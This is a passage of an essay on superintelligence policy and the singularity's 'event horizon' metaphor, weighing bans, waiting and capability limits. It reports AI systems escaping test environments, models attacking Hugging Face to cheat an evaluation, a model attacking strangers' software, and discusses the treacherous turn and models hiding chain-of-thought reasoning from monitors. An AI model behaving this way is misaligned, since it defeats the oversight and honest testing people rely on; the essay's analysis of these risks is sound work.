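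It must also be possible to provide the proof. If the strong unpredictability claim is true, no evidence would ever be enough and the ban would be permanent, but if only the weak claim is true, developers might one day be able to provide the proof.

The best-known demand of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that, unlike a 2023 appeal, the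 statement was not a call for a temporary pause. The institute's reasons range from economic displacement and lost freedoms to human extinction, and none of them depends on a superintelligence being unknowable.

Experts can agree and be wrong. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident about the exponent of matrix multiplication until OpenAI's proof showed otherwise. A consensus on safety would be worth little unless it rested on evidence that others could examine. Public support is a separate condition, since people might reasonably refuse even a perfectly safe superintelligence. In practice the two may go together. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post, cited a poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development.

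In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), asks for "extreme caution" but not a ban. He proposes that developers build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough, as their AI becomes more capable. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce minimum standards for further development. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist.

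Pachocki argues from how developers make AI, without appealing to a horizon. Training produces systems too complex for anyone to describe fully, and the results sometimes surprise developers. He adds that more capable systems have to apply the values they learned to situations less and less like those in their training. Research could reduce this specific kind of ignorance.

### The value of waiting

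The waiting argument is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose that building a superintelligence now has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −1,000. The units are arbitrary, and only the proportions matter. The expected value is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10.

Waiting reduces the value of a good outcome by 5%, to 95, because people go without the benefit for longer. If they learn during the delay which case holds, they will build only in the good case, and the expected value is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. If they learn nothing, building later is worth 85.5 − 100 = −14.5, and the best choice is not to build. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a milder disaster.

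| Choice | Disaster worth −1,000 | Disaster worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −10 | 80 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, build only if good | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | −14.5 | 75.5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

With the milder disaster, waiting is the best choice if people learn while they wait, and worse than building at once if they don't. A delay is therefore worthwhile only because of what people learn or prepare during it. Irreversibility matters because it rules out the usual way of learning, which is to try something and undo it if it goes wrong. If people could easily switch off a bad superintelligence and repair the damage, they could build one now and see what happened.

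An obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose basing policy on such probabilities. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their view, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), insurers can set prices from records of past accidents, but estimates of AI risk have no comparable foundation. A single expert can also give very different figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%.

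The choice between building now and never building depends heavily on the exact chance of disaster. If the chance of the large disaster is 9% instead of 10%, building now is worth +1 instead of −10. The choice between building now and waiting depends on it much less. If waiting reveals which case holds, it is better than building now whenever the chance of the large disaster is above about 0.5%, so someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should both wait. For the milder disaster, the threshold is a little under 5%.

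The size of the disaster is just as uncertain, and some people would put human extinction at far worse than −1,000. But treating it as infinitely bad would make the calculation useless. Any chance of disaster, even one in a trillion, would then outweigh every finite benefit, so no amount of evidence could justify building a superintelligence. The same reasoning would rule out many ordinary activities that have a tiny chance of leading to extinction.

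### Would people learn anything by waiting?

The example assumes that waiting reveals the truth, but real tests do so only some of the time. Suppose people use the delay to develop a test that every safe system passes and that catches a share q of the dangerous ones. If they build whatever passes, the expected value with the large disaster is

85.5 − 100 × (1 − q).

Waiting is worth 35.5 if the test catches half of the dangerous systems, and it is still slightly better than never building if the test catches only 15%. Because the disaster is so large, even a poor test is valuable, provided that dangerous systems sometimes fail it.

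Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI with unfriendly goals would realise that people were testing it and would behave well until it was too strong for them to stop, so tests might not reveal its goals. He called this a treacherous turn. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares this argument with the sceptical theists' reply to an argument against God's existence. William Rowe imagined a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that the suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "doesn't seem to" to "probably doesn't". They argue that humans understand so little of reality and morality that God may have a reason beyond human comprehension.

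The treacherous turn also means that an AI may seem friendly in every test without being friendly, because its plans may be too long and subtle for people to follow. Danaher argues that Bostrom means this to be a deep problem, and points out that Bostrom even considers an AI that encourages its own destruction because it expects the engineers to build another with similar goals. If such plans are possible, it is hard to say what evidence of safety could be enough.

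If sceptical theism is right that people can't judge whether any suffering serves a greater good, they also can't judge whether they should prevent it, and rescuing the deer might be a mistake. Danaher thinks accepting the treacherous turn could have similarly far-reaching effects, and that this would either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give a further reason to accept it. He suggests that the debate needs better standards for claims about what is possible or probable for a superintelligence.

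How much a passed safety test should reassure people depends on how probable it is, not merely whether it is possible, that a dangerous AI would pass. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and safe AIs always pass. If a dangerous AI were also certain to pass, a pass would leave that chance unchanged. If a dangerous AI passed only one time in five, a pass would reduce the chance to about 2%. Researchers can investigate how well AI systems deceive their testers, starting with systems too weak to do it well, and they can also examine what happens inside a system. Sceptical theists cannot study God by either method.

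However, Pachocki reports that one of the main ways of looking inside a model is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's most important check has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries not to train this reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any out.

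*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher who was one of the early developers of Lean, is more pessimistic. It argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human control, so a more careful pace will not be enough to limit the long-term risk. In the example, q would fall towards zero, and with a large disaster the best choice would be not to build. "Almost nothing" may be too strong, because AISI learned a great deal from Mythos 5, which rarely suspected a test. But newer models suspect tests more often, so the researcher is probably right that experiments will reveal less.

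Pachocki sees another problem with waiting. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training, and he thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, people who stopped building altogether would lose some of the benefit and might learn little. He also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need capable, aligned AI to defend them against dangerous AI. These considerations favour small steps with a check after each one, which works as long as no step is irreversible, but nobody knows which step would be.

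### The odds of a good goal

The bad-goals argument is more ambitious because it concludes that disaster is likely, not just that nobody has ruled it out. Bostrom's version, as Danaher sets it out, adds to the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence the premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. It would probably seek more resources, and humans could easily become extinct because they consist of useful resources and depend on many others. Bensinger and colleagues write that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

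Nobody can count the possible goals, and even if most of them were bad, it would not follow that a superintelligence would probably have a bad one, because developers try to shape its goals through training. The argument depends mainly on the premise that they cannot do this precisely enough. Today's models provide some support for that premise, since training has repeatedly produced behavior that nobody intended. But the models also do what their developers want most of the time, and nobody knows how precise the training would have to be.

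Some people object that if a superintelligence's goals are unknown, they might just as well be good. Vinge suggested that a mind built from scratch might be "much more benign" than people, whose evolutionary past makes them treat competition as deadly. Danaher has some sympathy for the idea of moral convergence, if there are objective moral truths to converge on.

One reply is that bad outcomes are easier to reach than good ones. People need air, water, food and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. An agent that rearranged the Earth for a purpose unrelated to people would be far more likely to destroy these conditions than to improve them, just as a random change to a working engine is more likely to break it than to improve it. This reply relies on facts about humans and requires little knowledge of the AI. It fails if the agent's goal gives it no reason to change much, or if people matter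 to the goal in some way.

A second reply accepts the symmetry. Suppose that a benefit of 100 and a loss of 100 are equally likely. Building now has an expected value of 0, but waiting to find out which it will be, and building only if it is the benefit, has an expected value of 47.5 after the 5% reduction for delay. Information is most useful when we don't know whether an outcome will be good or bad. The symmetry objection therefore weakens the bad-goals argument but not the argument for waiting.

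The bad-goals argument is also a prediction about a superintelligence. A writer cannot consistently tell readers both that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity and that a superintelligence will probably kill them. Bensinger and colleagues do not need the strong unpredictability claim. They argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. Both claims concern its general features, so people can accept or dispute them while agreeing that nobody could foresee its individual actions.

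### If nothing at all could be known

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that the strong claim undermines caution. People convinced of it, he wrote, would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how their actions now would affect the world afterwards. On this view, safety research or giving the machine kind values instead of cruel ones might make the outcome better or worse, and nobody could say which was more likely.

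People who accept the strong claim might reply that they can still refuse to build a superintelligence, because they know roughly what the world is like without one and may prefer it to a world they know nothing about. But that preference needs a reason, since someone with a fatal illness and no other hope of a cure might prefer the unknown world. If the strong claim is true, nobody could defend the 10% or the −1,000 in the waiting example, and delay could not teach people anything about the unknown world. Preferring the familiar world would then express an attitude towards the unknown, and other people could reasonably have a different one.

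The weak claim supports caution better than the strong claim does. The burden-of-proof argument requires only that people cannot yet rule out a catastrophe and that they accept the rule about who has to prove what. The waiting argument requires the weak claim to be true and the strong claim to be false, because there must be something people don't know yet but could find out. The weak claim does not support the bad-goals argument, because the general features people can foresee might be good or bad. That argument needs its own evidence about training and goals.

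### Could anyone hold it back?

All this assumes that people can choose whether and when to build a superintelligence, which Vinge doubted. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He also rejected building rules into a superhuman mind. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

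Vinge thought that people could influence the singularity's initial conditions, which he compared to the small events that set off an avalanche. He looked closely at improving human minds with computers instead of building separate machines. He had hoped this would be clearly safer, but worried that it would create "a rather sinister elite" and concluded only that it might give people more options. Even this modest hope conflicts with the strong unpredictability claim, because if the world after the singularity were completely unknowable, nobody would have grounds for preferring one set of initial conditions to another.

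Competition changes the waiting example but does not always reverse it. Suppose that while a careful developer waits, a careless one may build a superintelligence first, with a 20% chance of disaster instead of 10%. That outcome has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If waiting would otherwise reveal the truth, it is still better than building now unless the careless rival has more than about a 46% chance of building first. A developer can therefore fear superintelligence and still hurry to build it, and two developers who each think the other careless may both hurry. An agreement that both could verify would help them more than extra caution by either one.

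Recent events are evidence against the strictest form of Vinge's view. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. The company described the competitive disadvantage as real. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) explains that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the internal numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

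So companies will give up some advantage for safety, but these delays last weeks, and a satisfactory theory of generalization could take years. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he does not think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate AI research. He is acknowledging the competitive pressure that Vinge described, and is subject to it himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases Pachocki as saying that people can steer AI progress, and have so far mostly steered it towards recursive self-improvement.

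### A limit on how far AI exceeds people

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that AI companies agree on shared limits. The companies would limit how smart a superintelligence could be relative to people, and could raise that limit as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest log-perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, as a common measure alongside other tests. Crossing the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

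Their reason differs from the bad-goals argument. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A lack of understanding does not always lead to a bad outcome. Deep Blue's owners could get the result they wanted without understanding its moves, but they had chosen the goal and could end the match. If a superintelligence ran an economy for reasons nobody could follow, people might be well off and still have no real say in what happened next. Whether that would be bad depends on how much they value making their own decisions, even when something else would make better ones.

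In a podcast interview released on 6 December, Altman said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if someone started full recursive self-improvement, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he wants them so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he called himself a natural accelerationist and said he regretted concluding that a cap was needed. He didn't think the limits had to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.

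Vinge thought people would lose foresight whatever they decided, while Altman thinks they could avoid this by agreeing to stay within a limit. Such a policy works only if someone can tell how close the limit is.

Critics noticed that the proposal does not specify the limit. Constantin points out that the post sets no first threshold, names nobody to check that companies comply and includes no penalty if they don't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Faisal adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because the company calculated them on its own private code. Amodei's proposals of the same day were detailed and involved legislation, while Altman and Brockman did not mention governments. Sanders reports, however, that in the December interview Altman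 did want governments to impose a limit. Landymore mocks the chief executive of one of the world's biggest AI companies for worrying that AI is moving too fast, as though nobody could slow it down.

An opening proposal can reasonably leave the numbers to negotiation, and OpenAI's pause in September shows that it will sometimes act alone. The choice of measure is a more basic problem. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, while Altman wants people to be able to predict the future, including what AI will do. A model's score may not show how predictable its behavior is. Mythos 5 and its immediate successor behaved very differently in AISI's exercises, and nobody could have used a cap on capability to tell which of them would attack strangers. Language models have also been better than people at guessing the next word for years, so there is no obvious score for "as smart as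 a human" from which to set a limit. The test of whether people can still monitor a model is closer to what Altman wants, though Pachocki says OpenAI's main method of monitoring is getting weaker.

### Is there a step to delay?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that these proposals share. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people should think of AI as they do earlier technologies. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*). They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and controlling it to become a growing share of human work. Narayanan's slides, in *AI as Normal Technology*, say AI's transformative effects will take decades. If they are right, there is no single irreversible step to delay, and a policy of trying to delay one would hold back useful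 technology without any benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic interventions meant to control a superintelligence will make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In that case, AI's drawbacks will probably resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A strict licensing system, for example, might leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience by protecting democratic institutions and strengthening the technical defences that society would need whatever AI becomes.

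In the waiting example, this objection means that the assumed loss from delay is too small. If waiting lost 20% of the benefit instead of 5%, waiting and learning would be worth 72. That is still much better than building now if the disaster is worth −1,000, but worse than the 80 from building now if the disaster is worth −100. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world much closer to the case with the milder disaster. But they agree with the waiting argument that information is valuable, and they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal in its own right.

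*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. The paper still allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that it would be too dangerous for Western countries to slow down their defences while their adversaries speed up their attacks. Someone can therefore take superintelligence seriously and still oppose a slowdown. Pachocki similarly considers the need for defence the best argument against slowing down.

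The two views may also apply to different systems. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* contrasts a "normal technology" school with one concerned with superintelligence. It associates the first school with AI about as capable as the systems available when it was published, and recommends few new rules for such AI. This leaves room for stricter treatment of much more capable systems, but someone then has to decide which systems belong in which category.

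Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where AI's effects depend on businesses and public bodies changing how they work, which usually takes years. It is weaker for accidents during development, because these can happen before anyone adopts the technology. For example, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software during a test, which would have happened even if no business had ever bought the model.

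## Why singularity writing keeps returning to the horizon

Narayanan and Kapoor see no boundary for humanity to cross, but even people who expect a gentle change sometimes say we have crossed one. In June 2025, Altman wrote "We are past the event horizon" at the start of an essay arguing that life would go on much as before. The image was more than 40 years old by then, and Vinge had conceded in 1998 that some of its implications are false.

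The horizon metaphor may have lasted for at least five reasons. It suits a problem novelists have, it combines several ideas, later writers copied it, it resembles religious language about the end of the world, and nobody can say exactly where the horizon is. All five could be true, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### A problem for novelists

Vinge traced his interest in the subject to a story he could not write, about a human with superhuman intelligence. In his fiction of the mid-1980s, he never showed readers the superhuman minds, so he did not have to write their thoughts. As Brand describes the plot, the characters are sealed off from time in devices called "bobbles", and when they come out, everyone else has vanished from the Earth. They work out that inventions which used to take years had begun to arrive in months and then in days, until the record stopped.

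Vinge also had to keep the singularity from coming too early. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, recounts that Vinge invented a plague war to slow progress, and that his singularity still came shortly after 2210. Vinge apologised for the slow pace of AI in the book, saying he "needed civilization to last long enough to hang a plot on it".

This is good evidence about Vinge, but the wider idea did not begin with novelists' difficulties. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, says it has a long history in computer science that includes von Neumann, Ulam and Good. The oldest text he mentions is a novel, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), but he cites it for the worry that machines would out-reason people. Good was not writing fiction when he declined to guess what principles later machines would devise. The novelist's problem also can't explain why Kurzweil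 and Altman use the image in forecasts.

### One image for three ideas

A horizon suggests speed, ignorance and no way back, all together. It is hard to prove that writers choose the metaphor for this reason, but a 2004 discussion provides some evidence. Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in electronic form, asked for alternatives in a blog post, *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. He thought the word was meaningless to people who didn't know the mathematics and wrong for those who did, because history would have no undefined point.

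Templeton suggested a "blind corner", a sharp turn that people cannot see around until they reach it. He immediately noticed that this image did not convey acceleration, and that flying off a cliff would do so better. Broderick replied in the comments that "the Curtain" and "the Wall" had the same defect, and recommended "the Spike", the title of his own book. Both wanted an image that conveyed several things at once, but two people on one blog are not enough evidence of what most writers want.

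Brand thought the metaphor also appealed to people because it matched the distortion they feel when the pace of events pulls at them and part of them resists. Gravity near a black hole similarly stretches a falling traveller "like taffy".

Combining the ideas makes them easy to confuse. In a 2026 reply to a reader, the technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote that the old-fashioned singularity was a transition to a new state, "like a black hole horizon", and that people later conflated it with the intelligence explosion that was supposed to cause it. He admitted to making the same mistake and wanted to separate the two, because he thinks such a transition could come well before any explosion.

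### Copying from Vinge and from popular physics

The best-documented explanation is that later writers copied the image. Brand credits Vinge with the metaphor and quotes Hawking on the physics. Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) also begins with black holes and credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to technology. But Kelly defines a singularity as the threshold past which no information can escape, which is the definition of the horizon. Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's school, "Event Horizon", now appears in a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, where newcomers can learn it as a standard label.

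Copying explains how the horizon image spread, but not why writers chose it over two alternatives that never became the name of a school. Vinge's most famous essay used the image of an "opaque wall". Maxwell's "singular points" had been available since the nineteenth century, and Transpolitica notes that he too wrote that prediction "becomes impossible" at such a point.

### Kurzweil on seeing past the horizon

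Kurzweil borrowed the horizon image and supported it with estimates of computing power. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he denies that anything would become infinite and estimates that the whole universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second. He puts a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^19, and the civilisation of 2099 at 10^60. He asks how people with such brains could imagine what that civilisation would think and do.

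The comparison sets a single brain against an entire civilisation, but even eight billion brains pooled together would fall short by a factor of at least 10^31. This gap still wouldn't make the future civilisation unpredictable in every respect. Nobody could calculate the path of every molecule in a bottle of gas, but a thermometer and a simple formula are enough to predict how the pressure will change when the bottle gets warmer.

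Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He thought people could have "meaningful insights" into the world after the singularity, just as physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he told Kelly that his metaphor referred to the event horizon, not to a point of infinity. Seeing past the horizon was "difficult rather than impossible", because the faint radiation that Hawking predicted might carry information out.

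Kurzweil's main argument weakens the strong unpredictability claim, since people can reason about things they can't observe. But physicists reason about black holes using a theory that has passed many tests outside them, and nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligent societies. Kurzweil relies mostly on trends in computing power, which can show how much calculation a future society could do but not what it would use the calculation for.

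In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil takes the metaphor from the infinitely dense point at the centre of a black hole instead of the event horizon. He keeps it because it "captures our inability to comprehend" so large a change with present intelligence, and says nobody can be confident what life will be like afterwards. But he thinks this limit applies to people as they are now, and expects them to overcome it as they merge with AI, enhancing their minds fast enough to adapt.

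### The language of the end times

Several of the commentators in Hanson's 1998 discussion thought the singularity sounded like religion. The novelist David Brin saw it as part of a long tradition of hopes for transcendence, which people had once pursued through prayer and later through science and technology. His earlier examples were Marxism, eugenics and the enthusiasm for nuclear power. He warned that such hopes often came with contempt for contemporary society. Yet Brin believed a singularity was very likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save people, which is a reason to want a singularity but weak evidence that one will happen.

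Max More saw "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" in the idea of the singularity, and thought its appeal was a reason to examine it critically. Anders Sandberg was most worried about the version in which people turn into something unknowable. He thought discussions of it often stopped at the claim that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, much as believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". He also thought it made people feel helpless, because they came to see the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable.

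Some enthusiasts used religious words themselves. Before he changed his mind, Yudkowsky called the final stage the "Techno-Rapture" and wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. Brand reported that some people had agreed on 2035 as the approximate date of their "techno-rapture".

Vinge's reply to Brin is the best evidence that such feelings influenced the idea. He suspected he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He also had a strong emotional response to Yudkowsky's essay, which he took as a reason to be careful. He observed that many successful ideologies had claimed something was both good and inevitable, whether or not the claim was true.

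In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI. They also fit Kurzweil's 2024 book well. Kurzweil complains of "the frailties of our biology", expects life on Earth to become profoundly better, and looks forward to minds no longer "shackled" to their genes. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract in ThePrint from a later book, Geraci makes the stronger historical claim that technology's promise of salvation has its roots in Christian theology.

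In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who fear AI. Thelot describes a six-stage pattern in which a flawed world receives a prophecy, suffers a tribulation, is nearly destroyed, is saved by an intervention and becomes a utopia. In the AI version, the saviour is the researcher who solves alignment. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

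This conclusion does not follow. One of Thelot's examples of a secular intervention is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. An asteroid could be on course for the Earth however familiar the story sounds, and people would find out by measuring its orbit. Fears about AI likewise need checking against evidence about AI.

The religious explanation also fits the horizon less well than it fits the singularity in general. End-times writing usually describes what comes afterwards, as in the prophecy Thelot quotes from Isaiah, that the wolf will live with the lamb and a little child will lead them. Vinge's wall, by contrast, hides everything behind it. Religious hopes may help to explain why people find the singularity exciting, but apart from what Vinge wrote about himself, the idea that they made the horizon image last is conjecture.

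### A horizon with no fixed place

A walker never reaches the horizon, because it moves as the walker does. In the open discussion of 1998, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity likewise "is ALWAYS in the future" and that nobody would ever reach it, because people's imaginations would grow along with their intelligence. Another participant, den Otter, replied that it is more useful to define the singularity as beginning when superintelligence appears, which makes it a real event with a date.

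Kelly, who called the singularity a "traveling mirage", gave Lorrey's view a mathematical form. One of Kurzweil's charts plots major events in the history of life and technology against how long ago they happened, on a scale where each equal step is ten times closer to the present. Such a scale always runs towards the moment when someone draws the chart. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, he could have concluded that the singularity was due then. Ordinary exponential growth has no special date either. If a quantity doubles every year, the curve ahead looks steep and the curve behind looks flat from any point on it.

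Kurzweil agreed that nobody should extend that chart to the present, and that exponential growth is smooth. But he pointed out that the same number of doublings can have very different consequences. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand people cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million and changed the world. Kelly's argument also fails for growth faster than exponential. In the simple model with r = 1.5, the curve becomes infinite in year four, no matter when the observer looks at it.

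Not every writer can move the singularity at will. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that it would come in about 2045, and he kept that date in 2024. His earlier book was about "glimpsing a distant horizon" and the later one about "the last miles", as one would expect of someone approaching a fixed point. Altman is a better example of a writer who can move the singularity, because he names no date.

### Altman's three phrases

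Altman described humanity's position relative to the singularity in three different ways within 18 months. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that we had passed the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said we were "in the singularity", and in December that we were "on the eve" of it.

The June 2025 phrase means that people will not reverse a process that has begun. It cannot mean that the future is hidden, because the essay makes predictions for particular years and says near the end that most of the path ahead "is now lit". Altman expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and that year's results in mathematics proved him right.

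The phrase introduces a reassurance, though it sounds alarming. He writes that the world so far is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He names serious problems, including alignment, but closes the essay with the hope that humanity will pass "uneventfully through superintelligence".

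Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that the present normality might be the "calm before the storm", since the world would become strange when superintelligence was built, not when it was close. He argued that people also loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE, so Altman was promising little more than that people would be alive. He suspected a "semantic stop sign", a phrase that lets people avoid thinking about obvious implications, and read Altman's ending as a message that there was "nothing to see here" and no need to regulate.

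The metaphor supports Mowshowitz here, because a traveller who notices nothing when crossing the horizon still ends up at the centre. If humanity had passed an event horizon, an uneventful year afterwards would not be evidence that the outcome would be safe.

Altman's July remark expressed excitement. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said "This is the moment" and expected the result to be hugely positive. Days earlier, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post that mentioned the attack. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the models had been pursuing a task that people gave them and OpenAI had still been able to shut them down. In a singularity,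 he said, an AI would set its own goals and sustain itself.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object that a model's internal numbers do not change while it runs, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. They also doubt that machines can "surpass" people in general, because there is no single scale of intelligence on which to compare them. Their first point is correct about an individual model, but the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion runs from one model to its successors. Riemer and Peter accept that models help build their successors but reply that people still start each round, which is a good reason to doubt that full recursive self-improvement had arrived. Their most practical criticism is that talk of a rogue agent draws attention away from OpenAI's poor security.

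By December the phrase had a different purpose, as part of Altman's argument for shared limits on AI. According to Stanciuc, Altman said that "the SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco, was right that we are on the eve of the singularity. He expected the next models to make previously impossible inventions, perhaps including space elevators. He said the order of these inventions would probably be "very unpredictable" but the trend seemed certain, which is a version of the weak unpredictability claim.

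Saying that humanity was past the horizon in 2025 and on the eve of the singularity in 2026 is consistent, since someone falling into a black hole passes the horizon first. Saying that it was in the singularity in July and on the eve of it in December is contradictory, unless the word has changed its meaning. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, has suggested that society may already have crossed the threshold of artificial general intelligence, another term without an agreed boundary, without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). If the crossing can go unnoticed, the ordinariness of daily life can't refute a claim that it has happened.

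### Other images

Several writers have proposed alternatives, and each would change what readers expect.

| Image | Why people cannot see ahead | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction horizon (Sandberg) | After some date, events become too strange to predict or understand. | The limit belongs to the forecasters, and better forecasting could move it. |
| Concept Horizon (Alexander Chislenko) | Each observer's ideas reach only so far. | There is no shared date, and some people may already be past their own horizon. |
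| Spike (Broderick) | Progress is too fast to follow. | Attention shifts from ignorance to speed. |
| Fog (Hanson) | Possibilities multiply with distance. | Sight fades gradually, as it always has, with no boundary. |
| Blind corner (Templeton) | The road bends. | The ignorance is temporary and ends on arrival. |

Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no useful model of how their civilisation was developing. He expected research organisations to have better models than individuals, so the same event might be predictable to some observers but not to others. This dependence on the observer fits Vinge's claim about differences between minds better than the black hole metaphor does.

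Hanson's fog fits the weak unpredictability claim best, since people can make out large shapes in fog before they see the details. But fog doesn't suggest an irreversible change. A blind corner gives a driver a reason to slow down, which suits advocates of waiting, but the driver can usually turn back. One of Templeton's readers, Brian Hurt, suggested a "technological phase change". The rules that describe ice stop working when it melts, and part of the ice can stay frozen for a while. Someone who had seen only ice could not predict water by extending those rules, but someone who understood molecules might predict it.

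New names can also acquire the associations they were meant to avoid. Broderick chose "Spike" because of the shape of a graph, but Kelly wrote that critics used it to hint at the Christian apocalypse. Peter McCluskey, another commentator in 1998, proposed "the transcendence". Vinge liked it because it did not suggest infinity, though he noticed its religious associations.

### Did "unknowable" become a mental block?

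The most serious complaint about the horizon metaphor is that it discourages thought. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity "really does tend to create a mental block". Hanson said the word "unknowable" had kept many smart people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. He also asked Vinge to rebuke his fans, who Hanson said regularly attacked anyone who tried.

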